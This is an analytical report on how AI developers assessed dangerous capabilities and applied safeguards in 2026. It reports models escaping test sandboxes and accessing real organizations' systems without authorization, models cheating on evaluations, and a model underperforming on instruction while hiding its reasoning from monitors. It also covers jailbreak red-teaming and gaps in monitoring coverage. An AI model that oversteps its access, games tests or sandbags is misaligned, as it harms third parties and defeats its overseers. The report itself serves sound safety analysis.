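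Anthropic's tests could not establish whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, but they still distinguished between models. Anthropic ruled out the need for ASL-4 for Opus 4, and the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day.

### OpenAI's two findings on Astra

OpenAI began from a similar position in 2026 but later reached a positive finding. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It had expert opinions and a few days of internal test results. It began tightening security at once and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

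Some of the early evidence was weaker than it looked. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. The flaws were public, so they might have been in Astra's training data, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, and instead recalled and used a different one from 2024. OpenAI responded by building a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

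The most direct evidence came from laboratory attacks on real products. OpenAI's specialists gave Astra a goal, source code and ordinary research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra broke out of the protected area in which a browser runs web pages. The specialists then realized that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account. On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra met the Critical threshold.

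Irregular, an outside tester, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model's success rate on attacks against real software and hardware was 63% on easy challenges and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges, and according to the system card, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One way to reach OpenAI's Critical level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" hardened critical systems. The published evidence that Astra can do this covers one browser and one operating system, and OpenAI tested both itself. Elicitation may explain part of the difference between OpenAI's results and Irregular's, since OpenAI let Astra use up to 64 copies of itself as assistants and run for more than a day.

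The other way for a model to reach the level is to carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given a general goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published three months later on December 1, provides evidence on this point. Zero Energy is a simulated company network, the hardest AISI has built. In earlier ranges, the designers planted a weak route for the model to find, but they did not plant one in Zero Energy.

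GPT-6 Astra broke into the network in AISI's cyber range in all 11 runs that finished, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, did so in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that successful runs took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429 for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the range and expected it to last much longer.

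Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several limits of the test. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Nobody was defending the network, so the results do not show whether the models could have escaped notice. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. The runs are therefore better evidence that the models can move through a hardened network than that they can get into one from outside. AISI nevertheless says that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating, particularly the part about devising new attacks from a general goal. That seems fair, because even with the extra access, both models had to find a route that nobody had planted, and they built their own tools to do it.

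### Anthropic's forecast in November 2026

Anthropic based its finding about automated AI research on a forecast. On October 26, 2026, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterward. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On November 10 it disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met. Zinner reports that in the system card for Anthropic's newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, the company said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

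The system card's statement and the determination can both be true because they concern different routes to the threshold. The system card said that Mythos 5.2 did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's research staff, which is one route. The determination was based on the other, a doubling in the rate of progress, which Anthropic can count even if it only expects the doubling to happen.

A good reason to allow forecasts is that a benchmark can show faster progress only after researchers have finished the work that caused it, so a company that waits for the trend to appear will be late. Anthropic's measurements were also very close to the threshold. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which reviewed the report with access to a private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations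 still leaned toward thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July 15. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low either way.

However, outsiders can hardly check the forecast. METR recalculated the July figure from existing data, but Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing the company's forecasts for future models. The filing does not specify which models Anthropic means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. The claim is more credible because a company has little obvious motive to exaggerate when it predicts that it will cross its own safety threshold. Readers would have much more reason to doubt the same kind of private forecast if a developer used it to claim that it was still safely below a threshold.

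### What goes wrong in the tests

A test is **saturated** when every new model scores near the top, and it can then no longer help a company show that a model is below a threshold. OpenAI retired two hacking tests for this reason before it assessed Astra, and it is considering retiring two of the four biology tests in the table above. Both are among the three on which Astra was over the threshold. Replacements take months to write and may not last, as AISI found with Zero Energy.

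**Flawed tests.** One of OpenAI's biology tests asked the model which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without saying how many would. Some interim versions of the model worked out that only one answer was correct because a setting in the test's software had a name containing "single_true". OpenAI has dropped that test and a set of research questions, some of which turned out to be impossible under test conditions. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A shortcut can make a score misleadingly high, although in a hacking test a clever shortcut may itself be a sign of hacking ability.

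A low score shows that a model lacks an ability only if the model was trying, and a model that recognizes a test may not try. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed test environment, and the agent worked out AISI's name, the identity of one of its staff and part of its research history. OpenAI has found that Astra sometimes reasons about how it will be graded. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the company's monitors detecting it. This does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to. But developers partly rely on reading a model's written reasoning to detect deliberate failure, and OpenAI found Astra better than its predecessor at keeping incriminating material out of that reasoning.

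Even a numerical threshold may depend on judgment. OpenAI introduced three new tests for the Critical level in biology and said that setting an indicative threshold for each was difficult. It chose provisional figures after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored well below all three thresholds. If a later model scores just above one, the conclusion will depend on how much OpenAI trusts a figure it has called preliminary.

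Thorough testing is also risky, because testers have to switch off the safeguards to see a model's full capabilities. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a hacking test. AISI later disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

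### Acting on uncertainty

Anthropic in 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 strengthened their protections before they knew whether their models had crossed a threshold. OpenAI's governance framework describes treating a model as over a threshold when the company cannot rule that out, even without direct evidence.

One reason for this is the size of the possible loss. If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a harm of size *H* with probability *p*, it is worth taking when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. A delay that costs $1 billion is therefore worthwhile if it has more than a 0.5% chance of preventing a harm of $200 billion, which is within the range that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls severe. Companies also need time to build safeguards, and proof may come late. AISI's evidence on Zero Energy, for example, appeared almost three months after OpenAI had released Astra.

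But the developer bears most of *C* and the public bears most of *H*, so a developer that considered only its own finances would wait too long. This is another reason to commit to the rule in advance.

These precautions have drawbacks, some of which affect customers. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and its release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company warned the new safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse and interrupt even tasks unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action, but when a software firm uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. The firm that built the bicycle shop's assistant could therefore have a task interrupted halfway through because of a threshold that neither it nor the shop has heard of.

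A more basic objection is that if every score is a lower bound, nobody can completely rule out an ability. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and AISI still noted that it might have succeeded with more time or different prompting. Taken literally, the rule would apply the strictest safeguards to every model. Companies avoid this by deciding how much doubt to tolerate. OpenAI classified Sol as High and not Critical, but its framework refers only to "appropriate safety margins" and gives no figure for them. The cautious answer can also become permanent, because a company that has already adopted the safeguards has less reason to fund the laboratory studies that could show they were unnecessary.

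## Matching safeguards to the threshold

When a company finds that a model has reached a threshold, or cannot rule that out, it uses its threat model to choose safeguards. Someone who wants a dangerous ability could steal the model's weights or use the product as a customer. The model could also cause harm without being misused, by doing something unauthorized while working on a task. One group of safeguards therefore protects the weights, and the other limits what users and the model can do.

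Much of the second family is meant to stop *jailbreaks*, ways of phrasing a request that get a model to help despite its safeguards. Companies look for jailbreaks through *red-teaming*, in which testers act as attackers, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find.

| Safeguard | Thresholds that call for it | How a company tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Security for the weights | Anthropic: known weapons, against opportunistic theft; new weapons and automated AI research, at roughly RAND SL4. OpenAI: strictest controls for Critical cyber ability | Simulated attacks on its own systems |
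| Trained refusal | OpenAI: High and Critical in cybersecurity | Share of jailbreak attempts that the model refuses |
| Classifiers on requests and answers | Anthropic: known and new weapons. OpenAI: High and Critical in cybersecurity | Red-teaming, bug bounties, automated attacks |
| Verified access | Same as classifiers, for users who need an exemption | Monitoring what those users do |
| Account enforcement | Same as classifiers | Investigating real misuse |
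| Monitoring of internal use | Anthropic: sabotage and automated AI research. OpenAI: models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Planted temptations, replays of past incidents |

### Protecting the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters and account checks. The copied model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but the thief can undo this with further training.

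The usual scale for this kind of security comes from RAND, an American research organization, which in 2024 defined five levels by the attackers that the defenses should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 should stop professionals making low-effort, opportunistic attempts, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4, or SL4, should stop the standard operations of the world's leading state hacking groups. For these operations, RAND pictures about a hundred specialists working for a year with up to $10 million and a government's help. Level 5 should stop the same states' top-priority operations. Google DeepMind has used this scale too, so the level 2+ it recommended in April for three kinds of capability is well below SL4.

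Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) matches the level of security to the attacker in the threat model. For known weapons, the attacker is a person or small group with basic training who is unlikely to defeat a serious security team, so precautions against opportunistic theft are enough. For new weapons and automated AI research, the attacker may have money, staff or the backing of a state, and Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

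That recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone. Its own plan at the AI-research threshold is less definite. It will carry out ambitious security research and report the results. In its public list of safety goals, Anthropic (2026) also aims to make most of a long list of security improvements by July 1, 2027. Nearly eight months before that date, it disclosed that it had met the AI-research threshold.

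The research has produced two prototypes. One imitates Anthropic's main systems running on isolated networks, to find out how much extreme security would reduce productivity. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within a year or two. By October it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, although the prototype had mostly left out physical security. The other prototype checks that a model's output comes from a particular set of weights, which would reveal an attacker who had secretly altered the model. So far it has found one harmless glitch.

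Companies can test their security by attacking their own systems, and OpenAI is investing in using its own models to do this continuously. But a company cannot test its defenses against the real tools of a foreign intelligence agency, so a claim to have reached SL4 would rest partly on judgment.

### Limiting what users can get

Trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model is rarely enough, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers. The data that would help someone modify a pathogen also helps with vaccines, and a model can use related material that remains to work out what the developer removed. Researchers have also tried to make trained models "unlearn" specific knowledge, but a small amount of further training may restore it. Developers rely more on safeguards that act when someone uses the model.

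One of these is trained refusal. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, as OpenAI reported in September. That is a large improvement, but attackers can try again. If each new jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker who tried ten would have a better-than-even chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59

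Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is rarely enough to carry out an attack. The arithmetic still shows why companies add other layers.

Classifiers are separate, smaller AI systems that check a user's request or the model's answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that when a classifier detects a restricted biology task, Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, answers instead. Some legitimate biologists therefore get a weaker model than they paid for, and Anthropic accepts this because misuse could be catastrophic. OpenAI also uses activation classifiers, which look for signs of misuse in the model's internal activity.

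Testers most fear a *universal* jailbreak, one that works on many dangerous questions with little change. Red-teamers spent an estimated 3,000 hours on an early version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding one that got detailed answers to most of the questions. Anthropic then opened a version to the public. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chats, and that four teams got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The earlier months without a failure therefore reflected the number of people trying more than the strength of the classifiers.

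Giving testers better information than a real attacker would have makes the test harder to pass. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes letting American and British government testers see the classifiers' scores so that they could refine an attack step by step.

Some people need the help that classifiers block. A security team, for example, may have to write an attack to test a fix, so developers verify certain users and loosen restrictions for them. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders, through a program called Daybreak Blue. Since 2024 Anthropic has required intensive red-teaming for any system open to the general public, but for sufficiently trusted users it has relied on access controls and monitoring.

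A professional background is not a sufficient reason to trust a user. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. This doesn't prove that the scientists intended to build a weapon, but it shows why a company has to keep monitoring users after verifying their identities.

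Account enforcement depends on this kind of monitoring. OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it considers risky, and looks for misuse across several of their conversations. Anthropic aims to have a system by January 2027 that investigates some cyberattacks with little or no human involvement. Both measures need records, but many business customers have contracts under which the developer keeps none of their data. Anthropic has said that extending those terms to every customer would greatly hamper its efforts to detect misuse, and it is changing its retention practices for certain future models. Enforcement is the hardest of these safeguards to test because a company can't count the accounts it missed.

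### Anthropic's automated attacker

In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty program combined. It was concerned about states, which could assign large teams to bypass its safeguards. Its policy lists stronger internal red-teaming among the measures planned for the AI-research threshold.

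Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares an automated red-teaming system the company built with the bounties it had run against its biological-weapons classifiers between April 20 and September 11. Both covered the same eight questions and the same three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 question-classifier pairs. The system beat the best human submission in 23 pairs and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic declared the goal complete on October 6.

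智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives many of the figures from a longer account that Anthropic published in November. In one bounty, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of the eight questions. Outside experts who attacked Anthropic's cyber safeguards reported success in 11 of the 22 combinations of task and model that they tried. In nine of those 11, they broke Anthropic's rules for the test by using a less protected model to help write or run the attack. The automated system, Anvil, succeeded in all 24 combinations under those rules.

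People still found attack strategies that Anvil missed. Anthropic had Claude sort samples of the attacks into 54 strategies. People and Anvil had both used 30 of them, only people had used 18, and only Anvil had used six. The human-only strategies were mostly weaker, with a median score of 0.38 against 0.65 for Anvil's own, but dropping the bounties would mean missing a third of the known strategies. Eight questions is also a small sample, and Anthropic designed, ran and graded the comparison itself.

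The comparison is encouraging about Anthropic's testing but less encouraging about its classifiers, since an automated attacker, Anvil, could get significantly harmful information past them within two days. An outsider would have trouble copying this because Anvil runs on Claude, and Claude's own safeguards blocked 97% of the attacker's sessions when Anthropic left them on. The outsider would need a similarly capable model without such safeguards, so the protection one company's classifiers provide depends partly on which models other companies release.

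Safeguards that an attacker can eventually defeat may still be useful if they make the attack slow and easy to notice. Anvil finished most tasks in 100 to 1,000 messages with the cyber safeguards off, but needed 1,000 to 10,000 with them on, and each extra message gives the company another chance to notice the account. Developers can also compare versions of a safeguard by how much they slow an attack. Successive updates to Anthropic's classifiers, which are meant to stop people from extracting a model's hidden reasoning, raised the number of requests Anvil needed against Opus 5.5 from 2,631 to 9,003. Extraction from Opus 5 in real traffic fell from 18.6% to 8.1% as the defenses improved, though Anthropic had made other changes as well.

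### From lists of controls to arguments

Anthropic's early policies defined each AI Safety Level (ASL) with a list of controls. In October 2024 the company made the ASL-3 requirements less prescriptive by describing what the safeguards had to achieve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still committed the company not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that kept risk acceptable. The February 2026 rewrite no longer lists controls for future levels. A developer whose model can help people make known weapons should now "make a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights.

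Anthropic's 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards is an example of such an argument. It starts from the threat model, describes the safeguards, presents the results of red-teaming and of the company's rapid response to new jailbreaks, and ends with an assessment of whether the safeguards are sufficient together. If testers later find a universal jailbreak, a reader can see which step has failed and what the other safeguards must make up for, whereas a checklist entry for "classifiers" would not change.

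Anthropic says it made the change because lists of controls for future models were too rigid. Attackers and defenses both adapt, and a list from 2023 would probably not have mentioned automated attackers like Anvil. A company bound by such a list could spend its effort on outdated controls and neglect better ones. OpenAI's framework is similarly open, requiring safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk but letting the company decide which ones do.

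When a company promises a strong argument rather than specific controls, outsiders find it harder to check whether it has kept its promise. An auditor can establish whether a control is in place, but competent people can disagree about whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment looks like, and would like third parties to judge the arguments. Changes are also easier to miss. When Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, readers could see the change because the standard named the attackers it covered. They might not notice the same change in a long argument that the company had partly redacted.

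*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, finds the new risk reports and public goals valuable but notes that they still rely largely on Anthropic's own reporting. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep.

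Lists also have a weakness, because a control can exist without covering everything. In August, Constantin reported that, according to Anthropic's risk report, the company's bioweapons classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. An auditor with a list could have ticked "classifiers" throughout that period. An argument for safety that assumed the classifiers covered everyone would also have been wrong.

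Goals with a date and a stated test restore some of the public's lost ability to check a developer's work. In February, anyone could read what Anthropic meant to achieve in red-teaming, and in October they could compare it with the result. But these goals are not binding. On October 19, three weeks before it disclosed that it had met the AI-research threshold, Anthropic retired a goal on checking its models' training and behavior against its published principles. It had done much of the work but had not tested its own safety arguments as extensively as it had intended.

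### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a hacking test. According to Anthropic's summary of the disclosure in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, several models used a previously unknown security flaw to escape an isolated test environment and then reached Hugging Face's live systems.

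OpenAI's existing internal monitoring focused on the uses it thought riskiest, which were its staff's use of frontier models and the largest training runs. It did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. Constantin reports that the monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do. Because OpenAI had used its estimate of the model's ability to decide whether to monitor it, no monitor was in place to catch the mistake when the estimate was wrong.

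The framework's main rule did not close this gap, because it requires safeguards during development only for Critical models, and OpenAI had not yet classified any model as Critical. Astra was not involved in the incident. OpenAI had not applied the safeguards used in its public products to the model under test. It later tested those safeguards as they were at the time and concluded that they would have prevented the breach.

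A rule tied to release makes sense if the danger comes from outsiders, because they cannot misuse a model they cannot reach. It fails when the model itself can act, because a model with tools can cause damage the first time someone runs it, even in a test.

After the incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, but the largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI described the measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not just a reaction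 to the breach.

Some of the changes concern containment. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation for any code a model writes, and has designed its networks so that breaking out of one part does not by itself give access to the internet or other internal systems. It has also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back permanent access rights.

OpenAI explained in August that the new monitoring works in stages. Activation classifiers check every token, the small unit of text that a model produces at each step, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. Since August 7, it has also applied the monitoring whenever anyone at the company runs Astra with tools.

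OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system detects concerning activity. If the alert is in the most serious category, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the work. Up to an hour could pass before anyone stops the model. That is short compared with the 29 hours Astra needed to break out of a browser in OpenAI's tests, but a model that already has access can delete or copy data in seconds.

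OpenAI estimates the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used for the inference it monitors (inference is running a model to produce output). Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If half of a company's computing went to monitored inference, the overhead would be about 10% of the total. That is still expensive, so a company has a financial reason to monitor only the work it considers dangerous. OpenAI missed the model that escaped because it monitored selectively in this way.

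Monitoring can miss activity that it does not cover or cannot interpret, and it detects a harmful action only after the model has begun to act. OpenAI says monitoring cannot replace alignment, which means training models to behave as intended. To test Astra's alignment, the company set up hacking tasks in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the problem. Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests that simulated the original benchmark, and Astra never did. The result is promising, but the evidence is somewhat weakened because Astra sometimes reasons about how it will be graded and may have recognized that it was being tested.

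By September, OpenAI had extended similar protection from training to release. Astra's customers get a version of OpenAI's internal monitoring in addition to the refusals and classifiers aimed at misuse.

Anthropic had left the same gap as OpenAI. When it reviewed its tests after the disclosure, it found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Its cyber safeguards were off for the tests, and a configuration error had let the models reach the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Since 2024, the company's policy had allowed it to rely on access controls and monitoring for internal use and safety testing, instead of the red-teaming it required for public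 products. That is reasonable for guarding against malicious users, since employees are easier to vet than the public, but vetting them does little to stop a model that acts on its own.

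## Deciding whether to go ahead

No set of safeguards removes all the risk, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to release the model or continue training it. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, company insiders make that decision. The three companies differ in what those people must read first, who can reverse their decision, and how far a competitor's carelessness can justify accepting more risk.

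### Who decides

At Anthropic, experts draft a risk report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide together whether the assessment is adequate and whether any development or release that depends on it can go ahead. After approving the report, they tell the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that Anthropic created to keep the company to its public mission. The board and the trust need to approve the report themselves only if an argument about marginal risk played a major role.

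Anthropic publishes these risk reports every three to six months, not with each model. Its staff can therefore start using a new model before any report covers it, and the next report has to explain whether that decision still looks reasonable. If the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analyzed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

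At least 200 employees see the full report, and any employee can anonymously flag a suspected breach of the policy. Employees can't veto a decision, but the CEO would find it harder to approve a report that many of its readers knew was wrong.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives the decision to the CEO or someone the CEO appoints. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leaders can reject the recommendation or decide without waiting for one. A committee of the board oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

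Google DeepMind is less specific. A model that has reached a Critical Capability Level needs a safety case that the appropriate governance body considers adequate. The February 2025 version of its framework named three internal councils that might approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold, but it gave no outside body a veto.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
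|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer | CEO or a delegate | Internal governance bodies |
| What they consider | Risk report and comments on it | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with a recommendation | Safety case |
| Who else has a say | Board and trust, if marginal risk is a major part of the case | Board, which can reverse the decision | No outside body named |
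| Test for remaining risk | Benefits justify the risk | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" severe harm | Safety case is adequate |

### How much risk is acceptable

None of the three companies gives a maximum acceptable probability of disaster. The section headings of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), for example, describe the expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and unnoticed misalignment that is both severe and pervasive as "very unlikely". Two readers could agree with both statements but have very different numbers in mind.

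OpenAI and Google DeepMind ask whether the risk is low enough, while Anthropic asks whether the benefits to the world justify it. Anthropic's test is more honest about the tradeoff, because a company that releases a model always accepts some risk in return for some benefit. But under this test a larger benefit can justify a larger risk, and Anthropic estimates the benefit itself while earning money from the model.

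If Anthropic relies on marginal risk, the benefits it considers may include its own ability to contribute to safety research and policy. That argument could justify almost any model that kept the company near the frontier. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's CEO, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can pull the rest of the industry toward better practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

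### How rivals' models enter the decision

All three companies allow for the argument that a model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere. Google DeepMind applies this argument when comparable public models have few safeguards. The company doesn't require its own safeguards to remain stronger than those on the other models.

OpenAI's version has more conditions. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements for that capability. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

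Anthropic requires approval from the board and the trust, and a fuller explanation. In its report, the company must compare its models and safeguards with those of competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It has also promised to say when it thinks a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the marginal risk is small.

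The argument works best for misuse, since an attacker can choose among models. Suppose two equally capable models are on the market, and an attacker has a 30% chance of getting dangerous help from whichever one they use. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker uses the other and the chance is still 30%. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds no risk, even though the two companies are together responsible for the entire 30%.

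It works much less well for accidents. Suppose each of three companies independently has a 2% chance of losing control of a model, with catastrophic results:

- all three continue: 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%
- one of them stops: 1 − 0.98² ≈ 4.0%

If the company stops, the overall risk falls by about 1.9 percentage points, nearly all of its own 2%, because a careless rival doesn't make the company's own accident less likely. Marginal risk is therefore a weak argument for going ahead despite the dangers that most concern Anthropic at its AI-research threshold, such as a model sabotaging the training of its successors.

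### Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. According to GovAI, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy replaced that promise with several weaker or narrower ones.

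| | Before February 2026 | Since Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause development and deployment | Delay in certain competitive situations; otherwise the company's choice |
| The most demanding safeguards | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the whole industry |
| Plans for future safety work | Required safeguards for each threshold | Public goals, which are not binding |
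| Public account of risk | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic explained the change by reviewing its 2023 hopes for the policy. It had wanted the policy to push its own staff to build safeguards in time, and that had worked, since the company developed its classifiers partly to meet the ASL-3 standard. It had also hoped that rivals would adopt similar policies, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within months.

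Two of Anthropic's other hopes had failed. It had expected that a model crossing a threshold would give it strong evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act. Instead, its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity", where tests could not show whether the risk was low or high. Even a long laboratory trial did not settle the question for biological risk, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had also hoped that governments would help with safeguards too difficult for one company, but US policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.

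Anthropic might be unable to build the hardest safeguards alone. It gave the example of the highest of RAND's five security levels, which RAND describes as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic said it could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the intent of the policy.

### The promises that depend on competitors

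The rewritten policy still includes some commitments to delay, which apply to what it calls "highly capable" models, those that cross the AI-research threshold. Anthropic describes three situations:

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
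- **All relevant competitors are careful.** There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic will delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** Anthropic could adopt something similar at no greater cost. It will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

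Under the new policy, Anthropic has to contain the risk when it is ahead, regardless of what others do. It has not promised to delay at all in a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The company was most worried about this second case, which may also be the most likely. The Next Web, a technology news site, summarized the policy as a commitment only to match competitors' safety efforts, which understates the commitment in the first case and overstates it in the second.

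The standard of evidence also favors continuing. Anthropic generally treats a model as dangerous if it cannot rule out that it is, but it has no firm duty to delay when it knows too little about its competitors to tell which situation applies. It will then use its "best judgment". The company concedes that it will lack this information in many cases, because AI developers keep much of their progress and security secret.

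### The debate over the rewrite

The main argument for the new policy is that Anthropic faces a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all the companies held back, but no company wants to hold back alone. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose the ability to research the most advanced models. In a remark to *TIME* quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

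A company can reasonably respond to this problem by promising to be careful if others are. Two companies that made this promise and could check on each other could both slow down without falling behind. But they would also be keeping their promises if neither slowed down. Someone has to slow down first, and Anthropic had said in its old policy that it would.

In February the company admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Events later in the year did not match that situation well either. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until late August, after the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after incidents of its own (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). It also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to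 meet security criteria before returning to its old job (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

One company paused, and its closest rival did not race ahead, at least for a few weeks. This is only modest evidence against Anthropic's argument, which is about much longer pauses. Both companies also had recent incidents to deal with, and neither stopped work altogether.

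A second defense is that an honest, weaker promise is better than one nobody can keep, which outsiders would rely on and the company would abandon under pressure. GovAI leans toward this view, and the November determination gives it some support. When Anthropic announced that it had met the AI-research threshold, it was still working on several of the security measures it considered necessary. Under a strict rule, it might have had to stop for many months, break its promise or rewrite the policy in a hurry.

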